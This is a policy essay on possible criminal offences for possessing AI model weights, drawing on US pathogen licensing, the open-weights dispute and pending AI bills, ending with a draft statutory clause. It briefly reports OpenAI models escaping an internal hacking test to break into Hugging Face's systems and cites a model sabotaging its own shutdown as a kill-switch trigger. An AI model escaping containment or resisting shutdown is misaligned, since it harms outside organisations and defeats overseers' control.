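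Criminal fine-tunes seldom raise an export question. A fraudster in Leeds who trains an add-on file to write fake bank emails and uses it on people in Britain hasn't exported anything, so an offence based on purpose fits much better. Export controls might apply to a seller with foreign customers. BIS already controls software specially designed or modified to create or deliver certain hacking tools, and a model fine-tuned for that work could arguably qualify.

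That category's history is relevant to any law on hacking models. When BIS first proposed the category in 2015, security researchers sent hundreds of comments, many warning that they would need licences to report software flaws to foreign colleagues or share samples of malicious code during an attack. BIS withdrew the draft and did not publish a version with exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks until 2021.

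## Which design would avoid the worst faults?

An offence limited to people who know that their copy is stolen would avoid the worst faults, because hardly anyone could commit it by accident. It would also do the least, since it would not cover published models or models fine-tuned for crime. Broader offences could cover those, but testing models before release and punishing suppliers would probably prevent more harm and threaten fewer innocent people.

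### Four possible offences

The narrowest offence would apply to anyone who possesses weights knowing that somebody took them from the developer without permission. American trade secret law comes close, but it requires a commercial purpose or a link to a foreign government, and it stops applying once a leaked model is generally known. A new offence could drop those limits. It would still do little to stop foreign intelligence agencies, and it would matter less as freely available models became as capable as the stolen ones.

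A government worried about fine-tunes could instead punish people who possess any model with intent to commit a listed serious crime, such as a biological or ransomware attack. Courts would not need to decide which weights are dangerous or where they came from, because a distilled copy and an ordinary chatbot would count equally if the holder had that intent. But prosecutors would have to prove the intent, usually with the same messages and payments that would prove a conspiracy. The offence would be most useful against people who work alone and have not yet done enough to be charged with an attempt.

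For published weights, the fairest offence would be to keep a named model after official notice and time to delete it. If notice had to be a personal email, the law would miss a gang that downloaded the model through BitTorrent, because nobody would know where to send it. If an announcement on a government website were enough, the hobbyist with "Storyteller" could be guilty without having heard of the ban. Either way, security researchers would have to give up a tool that attackers would probably keep.

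A ban on possession without a licence would let licensed researchers keep the model. The government could approve a company that tests banks' defences and refuse someone with a conviction for fraud. But such a system would be hard to run for a file that anyone can copy.

### How the United States licenses dangerous pathogens

The closest working example is the American system for controlling dangerous pathogens. Like models, pathogens have legitimate uses, and a tiny sample can grow into an unlimited supply. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* traces the system to 1996, when Congress told the health department to list the most dangerous germs and toxins and regulate their transfer. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, Congress made unregistered possession a crime.

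The list now contains about 60 viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins, which the law calls select agents. A laboratory that wants one must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access, and the laboratory must secure its stocks, keep an inventory and report any theft or loss. Between 200 and 250 sites have held registrations in recent years. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which runs the system, carried out 196 inspections in 2024, almost one per site, and denied 18 people access.

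Several offences in Title 18 of the U.S. Code back up these rules. Under section 175, possessing a germ or toxin for use as a weapon carries up to life in prison. Knowingly possessing one of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies carries up to ten years. Under section 175b, a person who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years. So does anyone who transfers one to a person they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. Felons, fugitives and certain others may not possess select agents at all, and face up to ten years if they do.

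The peaceful-purpose offence doesn't require the prosecutor to prove a planned attack, and a similar offence for weights would share that advantage. But nearly every general model has a peaceful use, so the new offence would help mainly with fine-tunes that have almost none, such as one trained to help people release nerve gas.

Smallpox has its own section of the law, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. It also covers derivatives with more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. A similar threshold would not work for weights, because brief fine-tuning can slightly alter every number in a file and leave the model's abilities almost unchanged.

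A law on weights should refer to the official list by name, wherever the government publishes it, because a reference to a particular section of the regulations can go out of date. This has happened even with a short list of well-known poisons. In 2017 William Gibbs went to a hospital in Georgia after apparently getting homemade ricin on himself. Police found a bottle in his car that tested positive for ricin, and prosecutors charged him with unregistered possession. But the health department had reorganised its regulations in 2005, and ricin now appeared in a section that the statute didn't mention, so a judge dismissed the charge in 2018. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) called the outdated reference a "scrivener's error", and Congress corrected it that July.

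Updating the list can also be slow. The Department of Agriculture's final rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (APHIS, 2024), came out in December 2024 under a docket number from 2019. A list of dangerous models would become useless in five years.

Licensing has probably made research more expensive too, but Dias and colleagues found that productivity also fell for an unregulated germ. According to *Pathogen Security*, papers per million dollars fell from 17 to three for anthrax and from 14 to six for Ebola, which are both regulated, and from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium. If anthrax and Ebola research had followed the same trend as *Klebsiella*, a million dollars would have produced about 11 anthrax papers and nine Ebola papers.

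### Why a file is harder to license

Licensing works for pathogens partly because few people want them and growing them safely takes special equipment and trained staff, so inspectors know roughly where to look. But someone with a banned model needs only a drive and access to a computer. If 100,000 people had a banned model, an agency making 196 inspections a year would need about 500 years to visit them all.

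People also lose track of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Those the US government regulates as "select agents" have been found in unregistered places at least 100 times since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*. In 2014, staff clearing out a cold room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox. In a 2024 Federal Register notice, the government proposed requiring that such discoveries be reported. Forgotten copies of model weights would be much more common, because software creates caches and backups automatically.

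A licence doesn't guarantee that its holder is trustworthy. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters, but he died before any trial.

Licensing would be most practical for unpublished frontier weights, since only the developers, their cloud companies and a few testers need copies. For published weights, strict checks would exclude many small users with good reasons to have the model, while a quick online form would mostly give the police the names of law-abiding people.

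### Measures that need no possession offence

Testing a model before release is better than ordering people to delete it afterwards, because copies haven't spread yet. If the model fails, the government could forbid publication or make the developer remove the dangerous ability first. Testing can't help with models that people already have, and Chinese developers could ignore the requirement unless their government required similar tests.

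Governments could also regulate distribution. Requiring hosting sites to remove listed models would slow their spread to new holders without exposing those holders to prosecution. Making supply an offence would cover brokers, people who upload stolen weights and sellers of models fine-tuned for crime, all of whom are easier to catch because they have to deal with other people. Britain took this approach to nudification tools. Neither measure would affect someone who quietly keeps a copy.

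Bans on government purchasing would do the least to prevent misuse. Federal contracts are valuable enough to influence which models American companies choose, so the bans may reduce dependence on China, but they wouldn't deter ransomware gangs, which don't seek those contracts.

Oversight of hardware could do more. Companies that rent out large servers could check their customers' identities and refuse to run listed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that controlling computing power is the only realistically enforceable option, because chips, unlike software, are scarce and traceable. That seems too pessimistic about supply offences, but hardware checks would suit the largest models, which few people can run at home. They would miss smaller models, and checking what customers run could expose confidential work.

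The table pairs each possession offence with the measure that could do most of the same work.

| Possession offence | Closest alternative | What the offence would add |
|---|---|---|
| With knowledge of the theft | Supply offence | Reaches a buyer who never passes the file on |
| With intent to commit a listed crime | Attempt, conspiracy and supply offences | Lets police act earlier against someone working alone |
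| After notice and time to delete | Testing before release; duties on hosting sites | Reaches copies that people already have |
| Without a licence | Customer checks by server companies | Covers people with their own hardware |

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and told the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. The NTIA focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models and other tools. That is still a sensible test, but the NTIA was considering much weaker models than GLM-5.3.

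The argument intensified again in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models and officials reportedly considered restricting Chinese ones. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that 77 organisations responded with a joint letter defending open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

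Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. In the statement, Anthropic calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. It argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The same argument is a good objection to a possession offence that mainly leads companies to delete their copies.

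Anthropic wants chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Anthropic (2026) had already proposed in June that frontier developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

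Critics suspect Anthropic of using safety to burden its competitors. Mishcon de Reya thinks it is right to exempt less capable models, but warns that large companies can absorb testing costs more easily than small open-source teams, and that AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone. Both concerns are reasonable, and a public agency could address them by setting the thresholds and paying for small developers' tests.

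Supporters of open weights can point to uses that closed models don't serve well. Lawyers and other professionals may need to keep confidential data on their own computers. Mishcon de Reya notes that closed services often refuse to help with hacking tests, even authorised ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, worries that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

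They can also cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, while the commercial models available to the defenders still restricted abilities the defenders needed. Keeping the weights closed didn't prevent the attack, but that doesn't show that publishing them would have been safe, since many more people could then have removed the safeguards.

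The letter's signatories argue that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. That may be true of hacking, but Amodei's doubts that it holds for biology are persuasive, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches. A law that treats abilities in hacking and biology differently would therefore make more sense than one rule for all open models.

### Bills to block or shut down models

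The main AI safety bills in Congress regulate companies and would not punish people for possessing weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make certain companies keep the ability to shut down their models. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the model must also have cost more than $100 million. After a serious incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to turn the model off. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

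Such an order would not apply to downloaded copies, and the bill exempts services offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It would also require the company to preserve the weights, presumably as evidence. A law that ordered everyone to delete a dangerous model would need an exception for weights preserved this way.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July. It was still in committee in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends in January. Lieu will then join the leadership of a Democratic House, so he would be well placed to try again if it fails.

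A draft in the Senate comes closer to controlling weights. Negotiators wanted to make companies responsible for designing safe products, Rozen (2026) reported in September in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the final text counted publishing weights as a release, the government could stop an American developer before anyone else had a copy. But the negotiators had published no text, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

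Senator Hawley's other AI bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), explicitly treats an open-source release as deployment. Developers of advanced models would have to join a federal testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. However, the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a developer could apparently publish one that had done alarmingly well at hacking. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation in September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the same day that there was still no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

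### A model clause

A clause for the narrowest offence, possession with knowledge of the theft, might read:

1. A person commits an offence if they possess the weights of a registered model, or weights made from them, and know that someone took or copied the registered model's weights without the developer's permission.
2. A person also has this knowledge if they believe such a theft is very likely and deliberately avoid confirming it.
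3. A registered model is a closed-weight model on the agency's public register of models that could seriously help someone to kill many people or disable essential services.
4. The offence continues to apply if a thief publishes the weights, but ends if the developer publishes them.
5. A person who learns of the theft only after getting the weights is not guilty if they delete them or give them to the police within 14 days, or within any longer period the agency allows. A person with written permission from the developer or the agency is not guilty either. If there is evidence of either defence, the prosecutor must disprove it.
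6. "Made from" includes copying, compressing, fine-tuning and merging, but not training only on another model's outputs.

The register limits the offence to dangerous models. Without it, hobbyists who knowingly downloaded Meta's leaked LLaMA weights in 2023 could have been committing a crime. The agency would register a model after testing it, whether or not anyone had stolen it, so the register wouldn't alert criminals to a theft. If someone stole a model before the agency had tested it, the clause wouldn't cover that model until the agency registered it.

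The security researcher who uses a published hacking model commits no offence, because its developer released it. But if someone sent her leaked frontier weights and she kept them to check the developer's safety claims, she would need permission within 14 days. The agency must be able to give that permission, because the developer might refuse in order to protect its reputation.

Suppose the supplier of the firm's helpdesk system built it from stolen weights. The firm is not guilty as long as nobody there knows. Once the FBI tells the firm about the theft, it has 14 days to remove the model or ask for more time.

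If a buyer paid $5,000 on a criminal forum for an "unreleased frontier model" and told the seller not to say where it came from, his messages would show deliberate ignorance, and the developer's fingerprint could help show that the file was a copy. He would be guilty whether he wanted the model for a robbery, a terrorist attack or a collection. But if he was careless and believed the seller had permission, the jury would have to acquit him. Making suspicion enough for guilt would catch more buyers like him, but also hobbyists who had read an unconfirmed rumour about a model's origin.
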